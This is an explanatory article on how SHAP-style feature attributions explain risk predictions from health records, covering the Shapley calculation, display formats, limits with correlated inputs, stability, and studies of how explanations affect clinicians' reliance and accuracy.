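# How clinicians use SHAP-style explanations of risk predictions from health records

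## What a SHAP explanation shows a clinician

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction from a model. It produces a feature attribution, a list of the model's inputs with a number for how far each one pushed the prediction up or down. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP for machine-learning models in general, and medical researchers now often apply it to models that estimate a hospital patient's risk from the health record. A physician who opens such a tool may see a sepsis risk of 36% beside a long bar for lactate and a shorter one for respiratory rate.

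Software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision is called clinical decision support. The bars are added to this software to help the clinician judge the score. Researchers have shown them to physicians and nurses to find out whether they change decisions and whether they make wrong advice more persuasive.

### How a health record becomes a score

Most of these models are tabular, meaning that their inputs are named columns such as age, lactate and heart rate, rather than images or free text. A prominent example is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software. It predicts sepsis, the organ failure that can follow when the body reacts badly to an infection. Epic released the model's second version in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running at 731 hospitals, according to company figures in Wong, Currey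 and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes inputs that include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications. There are 66 inputs, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains that the software computes a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and shows an alert once the score passes a threshold chosen by each health system.

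Epic's first version was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum with one fixed weight per input. The second is an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees. A tree is a series of yes-or-no splits on the inputs, such as whether lactate is above 2 or heart rate is above 110, that ends in a number. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and the patient's score comes from the sum of their outputs. Nobody can tell from that sum why a score is high, because lactate may appear in dozens of trees and count for more in some patients than in others. SHAP reduces this to one number per input.

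Deterioration models work much the same way but predict a different event. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a boosted-tree model with 97 inputs that estimates whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The software fills in a missing value with the last one recorded. It stops doing this for lactate and blood gases after 24 hours, because clinicians tend to order those tests only for patients who are already getting worse. The "lactate" in an explanation can therefore come from a blood sample taken up to 24 hours earlier.

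Readmission models predict further ahead. Epic's version uses 27 variables, and staff can obtain a score at any point in the stay (*External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model*). Duke Health adopted it in 2017, when the federal Medicare agency was giving hospitals incentives to cut readmissions (*Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*). At three other hospitals, between 22% and 25% of the patients the model marked as high-risk were readmitted (*Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool*).

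Clinicians can easily mistake a score out of 100 for a percentage. In the validation by Churpek and colleagues, patients with an eCART score of 97 or more deteriorated within a day in only 14.2% of cases. Wong and colleagues compared four health systems and found that the Epic sepsis score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one and 37 at another. An attribution explains the model's score, so it has the same ambiguity.

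A treatment-selection model can look like a risk model on screen, but it estimates how much a treatment would change a patient's outcome, whereas a risk model estimates what will happen under the care that such patients have usually received. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* points out that comparing predictions with and without treatment is valid only with the methods of causal inference. If doctors have given a drug only to mild cases, the drug will look protective whether or not it works. *From algorithms to action* gives an example of how confusing the two kinds of model can cause harm. A model may accurately predict that lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and a clinician may therefore decide to spare them palliative radiotherapy. But if fast-growing tumours respond well to radiation, the clinician would be withholding it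 from the patients who need it most.

The meaning of a bar depends on what the model predicts. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* presents a model of how much each patient with this kidney disease would gain from steroids. One of its plots starts at the average treatment effect and moves to the individual's effect as the main predictors are added one by one. A feature that pushes the line up raises the expected benefit of the drug, whereas in a risk model an upward push means only that the patient's predicted risk is higher.

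### The Shapley calculation

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1951 as a rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the gain is the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction.

In an invented sepsis model with two inputs, lactate and respiratory rate, the predicted risk is 10% when neither value is known. This is the baseline. The risk is 20% with lactate alone, 16% with respiratory rate alone, and 36% with both. SHAP divides the rise of 26 percentage points between the two inputs. Lactate adds 10 points if it is included first and 20 if it is included second, so SHAP attributes the average, 15 points, to lactate.

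| Order | Lactate adds | Respiratory rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 16 points (20% to 36%) |
| Respiratory rate first | 20 points (16% to 36%) | 6 points (10% to 16%) |
| Average | 15 points | 11 points |

The two averages add up to 26. In symbols, the attribution to feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

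Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected output of the model when only the values in *S* are known. The square bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, both fractions equal one half, so lactate gets ½(20 − 10) + ½(36 − 16) = 15.

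In this example, abnormal lactate alone adds 10 points and abnormal respiratory rate alone adds 6. When both are abnormal, they add an extra 10 points beyond those 16, which the Shapley rule splits evenly between them. The split is fair by the standards of game theory, but it hides the interaction, which a physician might care about. A patient with high lactate and fast breathing is in a different situation from a patient with two unrelated problems, but the two bars look the same in either case.

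Real models can have many more features. Sixty-six features form about 74 quintillion groups, so in general software cannot try them all and must use shortcuts. The method also needs a way to handle unknown values, because most models cannot run with arbitrary blanks. Lundberg and Lee fill in the missing values with an average over the values other patients had. The usual shortcut treats the features as independent, which can distort the result when they are correlated, as heart rate and temperature are.

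A feature's SHAP value depends on the comparison patients, even in the simplest models. For a weighted sum with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose each unit of lactate adds 4 points to a score and the patient's lactate is 4.0. Lactate gets 10 points when the patient is compared with general ward patients, who average 1.5, and 4 points when compared with intensive-care patients, who average 3.0. Both figures are correct, so a clinician needs to know which patients form the baseline to interpret the lactate bar.

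Shapley values have become popular partly because of a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that assign each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. The attributions must sum to the model's output for this patient. A feature that is absent must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. These are mathematical properties, and they don't guarantee that a clinician can understand the explanation.

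### Units and displays

The worked example used percentage points, but many tools use log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Tree models commonly add up their trees' outputs on this scale and convert the total to a probability at the end. By default, SHAP explains the total before this conversion for classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, according to SHAP's *waterfall plot* page.

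On the log-odds scale, the same patient starts at −2.20 and ends at −0.58, with +0.95 from lactate and +0.67 from respiratory rate. Few clinicians have a feeling for what +0.95 means, and its effect on probability depends on the starting risk. It raises a risk of 1% to about 2.5%, 10% to about 22%, and 50% to about 72%. A long bar can therefore represent a trivial or a large change in risk. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also criticizes this scale because changes on it are further removed from the model's final decision than changes in probability.

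The waterfall plot is the most complete of the usual displays. It starts at the bottom with the average prediction, and each row above moves the running total right with a red bar or left with a blue one until it reaches the patient's own prediction. Grey text gives the patient's value for each feature. The largest contributions are at the top, and by default the plot has ten rows, one of which combines the smallest contributions. For the invented patient, the plot would start at 10%, rise to 21% with respiratory rate and reach 36% with lactate. The 21% is a running total, not the model's prediction from respiratory rate alone, which was 16%.

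A force plot shows the same numbers along a single horizontal line, with the features that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other. In *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, for example, features on the left push one patient's prediction towards death and features on the right push it towards survival. The plot is compact, but small contributions are easy to miss. Approximate attributions also do not automatically add up to the right total. According to the documentation for one R package, on the site Quantargo, the output value on the plot "will not make much sense" without a correction.

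The simplest display is a short list of the features that contributed most to the score, perhaps three to five, sometimes with arrows instead of numbers. It fits in a corner of a crowded screen, but it omits the baseline and most of the features, so the clinician cannot see how much of the score the list accounts for.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is an older method that computes attributions differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, runs the complex model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions, and a cap on the number of features keeps the explanation short. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, with sneezing and headache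 counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. Because the copies are random samples, a second run can give a somewhat different answer, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with a particular weighting of the copies. LIME's standard weighting does not produce Shapley values, so LIME and SHAP can give different lists for the same patient.

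### What an attribution leaves open

All of these displays describe the model. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on AI in healthcare, says that an explanation applies to the world only to the extent that the model has learned something true about it. A red bar for lactate means that patients with similar lactate levels had sepsis more often in the data, not that lactate caused the illness.

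A positive SHAP value for lactate also doesn't mean that lowering lactate would help the patient. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's co-inventor Lundberg, show the problem with simulated customer data in which they set the true causes themselves. Customers who reported more software bugs were more likely to renew their subscriptions, so SHAP gave bug reports a positive attribution. But heavy users run into more bugs and also value the product more, so the attribution doesn't mean that adding bugs would increase renewals.

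A health record contains the actions of clinicians as well as the state of the patient. Epic's first sepsis model had antibiotics among its predictors. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order predicts sepsis, but withholding the drug would lower the score while putting the patient in greater danger. *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU* lists mechanical ventilation and drugs that support blood pressure among its most important SHAP features. These are also treatments, so their effect on the score doesn't show that withholding them would make the patient safer.

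Even researchers sometimes mistake SHAP values for evidence that a treatment would work. *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons*, a study of patients with diabetes, recommends stronger anti-inflammatory or metabolic control for patients whose SHAP values point to inflammation. That may be good medicine, but it would take a trial or a careful causal analysis to show it.

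An attribution is also no evidence that the prediction is right. The Shapley values for a false alarm add up in the same way as those for a correct alert. Wong and colleagues found that, at the threshold where Epic's second model caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the hospital encounters it flagged involved sepsis. SHAP could have produced a complete and plausible-looking explanation for each of the false alarms.

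### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that clinicians would supply the medical knowledge that the arithmetic lacks. A doctor who sees the reasons for a prediction can use that knowledge to accept it if it is sound or reject it if it is poor. Researchers have terms for the ways this can succeed or fail.

Overreliance is following a model's output when the output is wrong. For example, a sepsis model gives a high score to a patient who has a fever and a fast pulse the day after surgery. The physician at first correctly thinks the cause is ordinary inflammation after the operation, but starts broad-spectrum antibiotics because of the score.

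Underreliance is rejecting a model's output when the output is right. For example, a deterioration model flags a ward patient whose need for oxygen has risen overnight, but the nurse attributes the rise to anxiety and calls nobody. By evening the patient is in intensive care.

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. For example, a discharge team sees high readmission scores for two patients. It books home visits for one, who lives alone with worsening heart failure, but overrules the other's score because that patient's frequent recent admissions were for planned chemotherapy.

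Predictions are harder to call right or wrong in practice than in these examples. If a model predicts a 20% risk of sepsis and the patient stays well, the model has not made an error, because four out of five such patients should stay well. Experiments usually avoid this problem by using cases that have a settled answer.

In many experiments, people also make a judgement before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the four possible outcomes when the advice differs from that first judgement.

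| First judgement | Advice | Person then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

The last row of the table describes underreliance. An explanation can improve the outcomes in one half of the table and worsen those in the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with example cases switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations. But they were also more likely to abandon a correct answer when given wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

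### Agreement, trust and accuracy

Studies of explanations report three kinds of result that are easy to confuse. Agreement is how often the final decision matches the model's output. Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Accuracy is how often the final decision is correct.

Physicians may often agree with a model without relying on it, because a physician who would have ordered antibiotics anyway agrees with the model without having used it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance as the probability that a person follows the model when the two differ. When the answer is a number, such as a dose, the usual measure is how far the person moves towards the model's advice.

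How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, or may trust one highly without ever checking its advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey in which nurses call an explanation trustworthy is therefore weak evidence of what they will do on the ward. The evidence on reliance is also limited, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

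Clinicians who agree with a model equally often can differ widely in accuracy. In an example adapted from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a model is right in 20 of 30 yes-or-no cases, and a clinician follows it in 20. If the clinician follows the 20 correct outputs and overrules the 10 wrong ones, all 30 decisions are correct. If the clinician instead follows all 10 wrong outputs and only 10 of the correct ones, just 10 decisions are correct.

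Counting errors of each type also does not fully show whether a physician follows a model too often. Suppose a physician and a model disagree in 100 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 80. The physician follows the model in 85 cases, 72 where it is right and 13 where it is wrong, and so makes 79 correct decisions. Of the 21 errors, 13 count as overreliance, yet following the model every time would have produced 80 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues attribute such contradictions to a definition that mixes two skills, which they measure separately. One loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. They calculate the second loss by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the model equally often but chooses the cases as well as the information allows.

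Explanations are supposed to help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but accuracy can rise without any improvement in that skill. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and people overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Explanations that make people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right, can produce such a gain where the AI is right more often than the people it advises, but they would do harm on a ward where it is not.

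## Whether attributions can reveal a model's mistakes

A clinician can use an attribution to catch a wrong prediction only if the attribution contains some sign of the error. Whether it does depends partly on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what the model computed. Researchers can study faithfulness without clinicians, by analyzing the method mathematically or by comparing several explanations of the same prediction. They have found that SHAP is least reliable when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in a health record.

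### Correlated inputs

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, that always match, and each is "yes" for half of all patients. The model ignores B and predicts a risk of 30% if A is "yes" and 10% if A is "no". The average prediction is 20%, so for a patient with two "yes" values, the SHAP values for A and B must add up to 10 percentage points.

The division depends on how SHAP fills in an unknown value. Interventional SHAP draws it from other patients, regardless of the known values. If only B is known, and it is "yes", interventional SHAP still sets A to "yes" half the time, so the expected risk stays at 20%. Conditional SHAP draws only from patients who share the known values. Everyone with "yes" for B also has "yes" for A, so the expected risk rises to 30%.

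| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 30% | 30% |
| B only | 20% | 30% |
| A and B | 30% | 30% |
| **Attribution to A** | 10 points | 5 points |
| **Attribution to B** | 0 points | 5 points |

In the conditional version, whichever input comes first gets all 10 points. The average is 5 points each, although the model never uses B.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two versions a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Conditional SHAP can expose a proxy, such as an apparently neutral input that stands in for race, but its results depend on which columns are in the table. In the earlier sepsis example, lactate got 15 points and respiratory rate 11. If the table contained respiratory rate twice, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive would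 give lactate 16.7 points and the two copies 9.3 between them, even though the patient and the prediction would be the same.

Interventional SHAP avoids crediting unused inputs, but it runs the model on patients who cannot exist, such as one with "yes" for A and "no" for B. The training data included no such patients, so the model's output for them is more or less arbitrary. A second model that adds 20 points for B instead of A would give every real patient the same risk as the first, yet interventional SHAP would assign all 10 points to B. Kumar and colleagues also describe how a developer can exploit this weakness by building a model that discriminates against real people but not in the impossible cases, which produces a reassuring explanation.

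Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, studied a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients from inputs including systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure. The mean always lies between the other two, but interventional SHAP may combine one patient's systolic pressure of 85 with another's mean of 95. Conditional SHAP avoids such combinations, but it may attribute a warning to systolic pressure when the model based it on the mean. A nurse who suspects that the systolic reading is wrong therefore can't tell from its SHAP bar whether the model used it.

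Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, is interventional in practice. TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for tree models, has both a conditional and an interventional version. The conditional version estimates the expectations from the training patients who reached each branch. It assigns zero to any input the trees never use, so B would get zero if the trees split only on A. Clinicians can't tell from the bars on the screen which version produced them.

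### From a bar to the model's behaviour

Even without correlated inputs, a SHAP value does not show how the prediction would change if the input changed. Suppose a model's only input is lactate, and it predicts a 30% risk for a patient whose lactate is 4.0. The average prediction is 20%, so the lactate bar is +10 points. If lactate rose to 5.0, one such model might predict 40% and another 20%. Both models give the same bar at 4.0, because with one input the bar must equal the gap between the prediction and the average. A physician who takes the bar to mean that more lactate raises the predicted risk would be wrong about the second model.

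Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general form of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP and any other method whose attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average, and which treats inputs separately whenever the model does. For any bar length and any behaviour of the model near the patient, a flexible enough class of models contains one that has both. This is possible because changing the predictions for the comparison patients can change the bar without affecting the model's behaviour near this patient.

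Suppose a physician uses only the bar to judge whether the model's score would rise or fall with lactate. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Here, sensitivity is the chance of recognizing a model whose score falls, and specificity is the chance of recognizing one whose score rises, both in the worst case among the possible models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a sum of 1, and reading the attribution bar is not guaranteed to do better.

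The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, so a particular model may behave better. It does not apply to linear models. It also assumes continuous inputs and models that can take piecewise-linear shapes, as neural networks can. Boosted trees produce steps, so they do not strictly meet that condition, although the lactate example works for them too.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five standard tabular datasets, none made up of patient records. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, while LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better. The numbers may differ for a hospital model, but the experiments show that the problem occurs in trained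 networks as well as in contrived functions.

A missing bar in a SHAP plot can also mislead, because the input may still matter to the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions whose exact Shapley values are zero for an input that matters to the prediction and non-zero for one that does not.

Software can check a doubtful input more directly by running the model again with a different value. If a physician doubts a lactate of 4.0, the software can replace it with 1.5 and show the new score. Subtracting the lactate bar from the original score does not give the new score, because the bar averages lactate's effect over different orders of adding the inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model repeatedly. A thorough search takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten inputs in one of their examples, but checking one doubtful value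 takes a single run.

### Changes from one run to the next

SHAP can also explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case fixed and reran two sampling-based SHAP algorithms, drawing 100 new comparison cases each time. In an example from lending data, two runs shared none of their top three features. Explanations changed between runs on several datasets, even for high-confidence predictions. Some common measures hide this problem, because small changes in SHAP values can reorder the list of features that a user reads. TreeSHAP's conditional version needs no such sampling, so a hospital with a boosted-tree model can avoid this source of variation.

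Retraining a model can change its attributions. If two inputs, A and B, are closely matched, one training run may rely on A and the next on B, with equally accurate results. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that with correlated inputs no importance ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and place every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but closely matched inputs were then reported as tied. The theorem concerns importance across a whole dataset, so it is more relevant to a hospital's review of a model than to the attributions shown for one patient.

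Some clinical feature rankings are stable. In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, researchers resampled data from 165 children 100 times, and the five leading features stayed in the top five at least 98 times. But explanations of individual patients can be unstable even when the ranking for the whole cohort is stable. For cancer records, *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends grouping highly correlated inputs before computing attributions and reporting the variation in each patient's attributions.

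### Tests on health-record data

Developers of clinical models seldom check their explanations. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023), a survey, found no quantitative evaluation of explanations in any of the health-record papers it covered. In a few of them, researchers had asked clinicians whether the important features looked sensible.

Brankovic and colleagues compared explanations of models that used records from major Australian hospitals. One set of models predicted deterioration, defined as an adult ward patient triggering a red-flag alert in the next eight hours, and another predicted whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers explained boosted trees with SHAP, and neural networks with both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which traces a network's output back through its layers. The methods agreed on the leading feature in 84% of deterioration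 cases and 55% of readmission cases, but on the top two in only 20% of deterioration cases and under 1% of readmission cases.

Explanation research usually lacks a recorded answer to check against, but the hospital's system had logged which measurement set off each alert, so Brankovic and colleagues could compare it with the leading feature in the explanation. For boosted trees with SHAP, the two matched in 48% of correctly predicted alerts. For the neural network, they matched in 69% with SHAP and 73% with Deep Taylor Decomposition. Administrative features, mainly length of stay, accounted for much of the shortfall. They led the SHAP explanation in 37% of the boosted-tree cases. Without those cases, the match was 75% to 80% for every method. The 37% figure also makes the 84% agreement between methods somewhat doubtful, since administrative features led in only 2.7% of the cases explained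 with Deep Taylor Decomposition.

A match of this kind measures clinical plausibility more than faithfulness to the model. If the boosted trees did rely on length of stay, SHAP correctly ranked it first, even if that does little to help a nurse. The comparison also left out false alarms, so it cannot show whether explanations of false alarms differ from those of correct alerts.

Comparisons of SHAP with LIME give varied results, partly because researchers measure different things:

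- **Overlap.** In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease.
- **Direction.** In *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults*, a study of dementia, they largely agreed on which features were important but agreed on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction for only about half of them.
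- **Order.** In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the rank correlation between SHAP, LIME and a third method was at most 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because the methods measure different things. SHAP and LIME define a feature's contribution differently, and the third method in the diabetes study measures how much accuracy falls when researchers shuffle an input. But a clinician who sees only one list cannot tell that another respectable method would have produced a different one. The disagreement over direction is a particular problem for anyone who reads a red bar as a warning.

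### The dispute over individual decisions

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods can help people study a model in general but cannot justify its output for one patient. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarize the reasoning before replying to it: a clinician usually cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a given patient, and so relies on unsupported intuition. A related objection is that medicine already accepts drugs whose mechanism nobody knows if trials show they work. On this view, a hospital should ask for evidence that the model is accurate and improves care.

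Cinà and colleagues reply that the first argument applies mainly to images. A highlighted patch of a scan may look like a kidney to a radiologist, but the model may be responding to something else in the same place. In a health record, each input has a plain meaning. If an explanation highlights body-mass index and glucose, a physician can consider whether those are reasonable grounds for the prediction. A physician who learns that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless may also distrust a low score. Clinicians already weigh conflicting tests, and Cinà and colleagues see the explanation as one more piece of evidence. They add that users' doubts about single cases can help developers find faults that affect many patients.

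A clear label such as "glucose" does not make the attribution beside it faithful, although the reply is right that such a column is easier to interpret than a patch of pixels. Correlated inputs cause problems in tabular data as much as anywhere. A physician's sense of what is reasonable can also mislead. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that explanations may produce confirmation bias, or may lead clinicians to dismiss a good model because its reasons conflict with medical knowledge. In the Australian data, a nurse who rejected every boosted-tree alert led by an administrative feature would have rejected 37% of the correct ones.

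Explanations are still useful when a model will be tested in a trial. Cinà and colleagues point out that a hospital can demand both, and that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial. Kumar and colleagues also see a use for explanations but are more cautious, accepting that Shapley values may help direct an investigation into a data error or a spurious correlation but doubting that they can provide a conclusive answer.

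### Errors that leave a trace

Attributions are most promising for catching faulty inputs. If someone enters a lactate of 1.4 as 14, the explanation may list lactate first with the value beside it, and a physician who has just seen the patient may doubt the figure and repeat the test. The attribution helps by picking out one number to check from among dozens. It helps much less when the mistake makes a sick patient look well. If a systolic pressure of 80 is entered as 120, the bar for blood pressure may be so short that a list of the top five features omits it.

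Attributions can also expose data leakage, in which the training data contain information that the model will not have when it makes real predictions. For example, a sepsis model might learn from a billing code that staff enter only after discharge, so it would do very well in testing but fail on the ward. If the code were at the top of the SHAP ranking, a developer would probably notice and remove it. A ranking with no suspicious features near the top is weaker evidence that there is no leak, because the leaked information may be spread across several columns that always match. With five such columns, conditional SHAP would split a 10-point effect into five inconspicuous bars of 2 points each.

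Sometimes the inputs are correct but the model weighs them badly. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a review, describes a high-risk patient whom a model classed as low-risk. LIME showed that the model had given too much weight to a normal resting electrocardiogram and too little to a raised NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. A cardiologist could recognize this mistake. However, the reviewers already knew the prediction was wrong, which makes it much easier to find a fault in the explanation.

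A SHAP chart has no bar for information the model never received. If a sepsis model has no input for recent surgery, its explanation for a feverish patient will list the fever and the fast pulse but not the operation. A surgeon may notice the omission, but if the explanation lists only the top few inputs, the surgeon cannot tell whether the model lacks that input or gave it little weight.

Other wrong alerts don't come from a fault that an explanation could show. Two patients may have identical values in every column when only one has sepsis. The model must give both the same score, and a deterministic SHAP algorithm will give both the same attributions.

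## Experiments on whether explanations change clinicians' decisions

An explanation can change a clinician's decision even when it reveals nothing about the model's mistakes. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers need to compare clinicians who see advice and an explanation with clinicians who see the same advice alone. If the comparison group sees no advice, the experiment measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

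### Prescience

Prescience is a system that warns anaesthesiologists when a patient is at risk of hypoxaemia, a low level of oxygen in the blood. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues developed and tested it with records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals (*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, 2017). A monitor already measures oxygen saturation throughout surgery, but anaesthesiologists who rely on it alone can respond only after saturation falls. Prescience estimates the risk that saturation will drop to 92% or below in the next five minutes. Another version estimates the risk for the whole operation before it starts. Both versions use boosted trees.

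The display gives the risk as a multiple of the typical odds, with purple bars for features that raise it and green bars for features that lower it. The bars are Shapley values on the log-odds scale, where contributions add up, so they multiply when converted to odds. In one example, a normal pulse multiplies the odds by 0.75, a low tidal volume (the amount of gas in each breath) by 1.4, a high body-mass index by 1.9 and all other factors by 1.2, so the odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times the typical odds. Prescience combines the features it derives from one measurement, such as averages of the pulse over different periods, into a single bar. This avoids dividing credit among near-duplicates, although separate measurements can still be correlated.

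Five practising anaesthesiologists looked at recorded data from operations and rated each patient's risk relative to normal. The study used 198 cases for the prediction before surgery and 523 for the predictions during it. Each doctor had Prescience's help with about half the cases. The researchers swapped the halves between two groups, so no doctor judged the same case both with and without help.

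The researchers scored the ratings by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case followed by hypoxaemia has a higher rating than a randomly chosen case that was not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

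The doctors' improvement was statistically significant for both tasks (p < 0.0001). However, the researchers calculated significance by resampling the cases, not the doctors, so the p-values do not show whether other anaesthesiologists would improve as much.

Doctors saw either both Prescience's risk estimate and the bars explaining it, or neither. A doctor who copied the estimate every time would have scored 0.81 during surgery, slightly better than the doctors' 0.78. Lundberg and colleagues also concluded that when doctors departed from the estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The estimate alone could therefore account for the whole improvement.

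Lundberg and colleagues projected that anaesthesiologists could anticipate 30% of hypoxaemic events with Prescience, up from 15% now, or about 2.4 million more events a year in the United States. The 15% is an assumption, and the projection relies on replayed cases selected so that hypoxaemia followed in about a third of them. They called for trials during live operations. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed the field up to March 2026 in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. They found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method, but that the models remained largely unused at the bedside and researchers still had no standard framework for evaluating explanations.

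### Weight of advice

Researchers can measure the influence of advice more directly by asking for an answer both before and after it. Weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first answer and the advice that the person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|F - I|}{|A - I|}$$

Here *I* is the initial answer, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final answer. Suppose a doctor plans to give 200 ml of fluid, a model advises 600 ml, and the doctor settles on 400 ml. The doctor moved 200 ml out of a possible 400 ml, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the first answer, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted the advice.

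The formula is undefined when the doctor's first answer already matches the advice, so researchers leave those cases out. The absolute values also hide the direction of the change. If the doctor responds to advice of 600 ml by cutting the dose from 200 ml to 100 ml, the formula gives 0.25, although the doctor has moved away from the advice. Some researchers omit the absolute values and count any negative result as 0. Neither version uses the correct dose.

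*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists weight of advice among the measures used in several studies. In other studies, researchers count how many decisions change. Researchers in one study also separately counted the changes to right and wrong decisions that explanations led people to make, which is more informative than the total alone.

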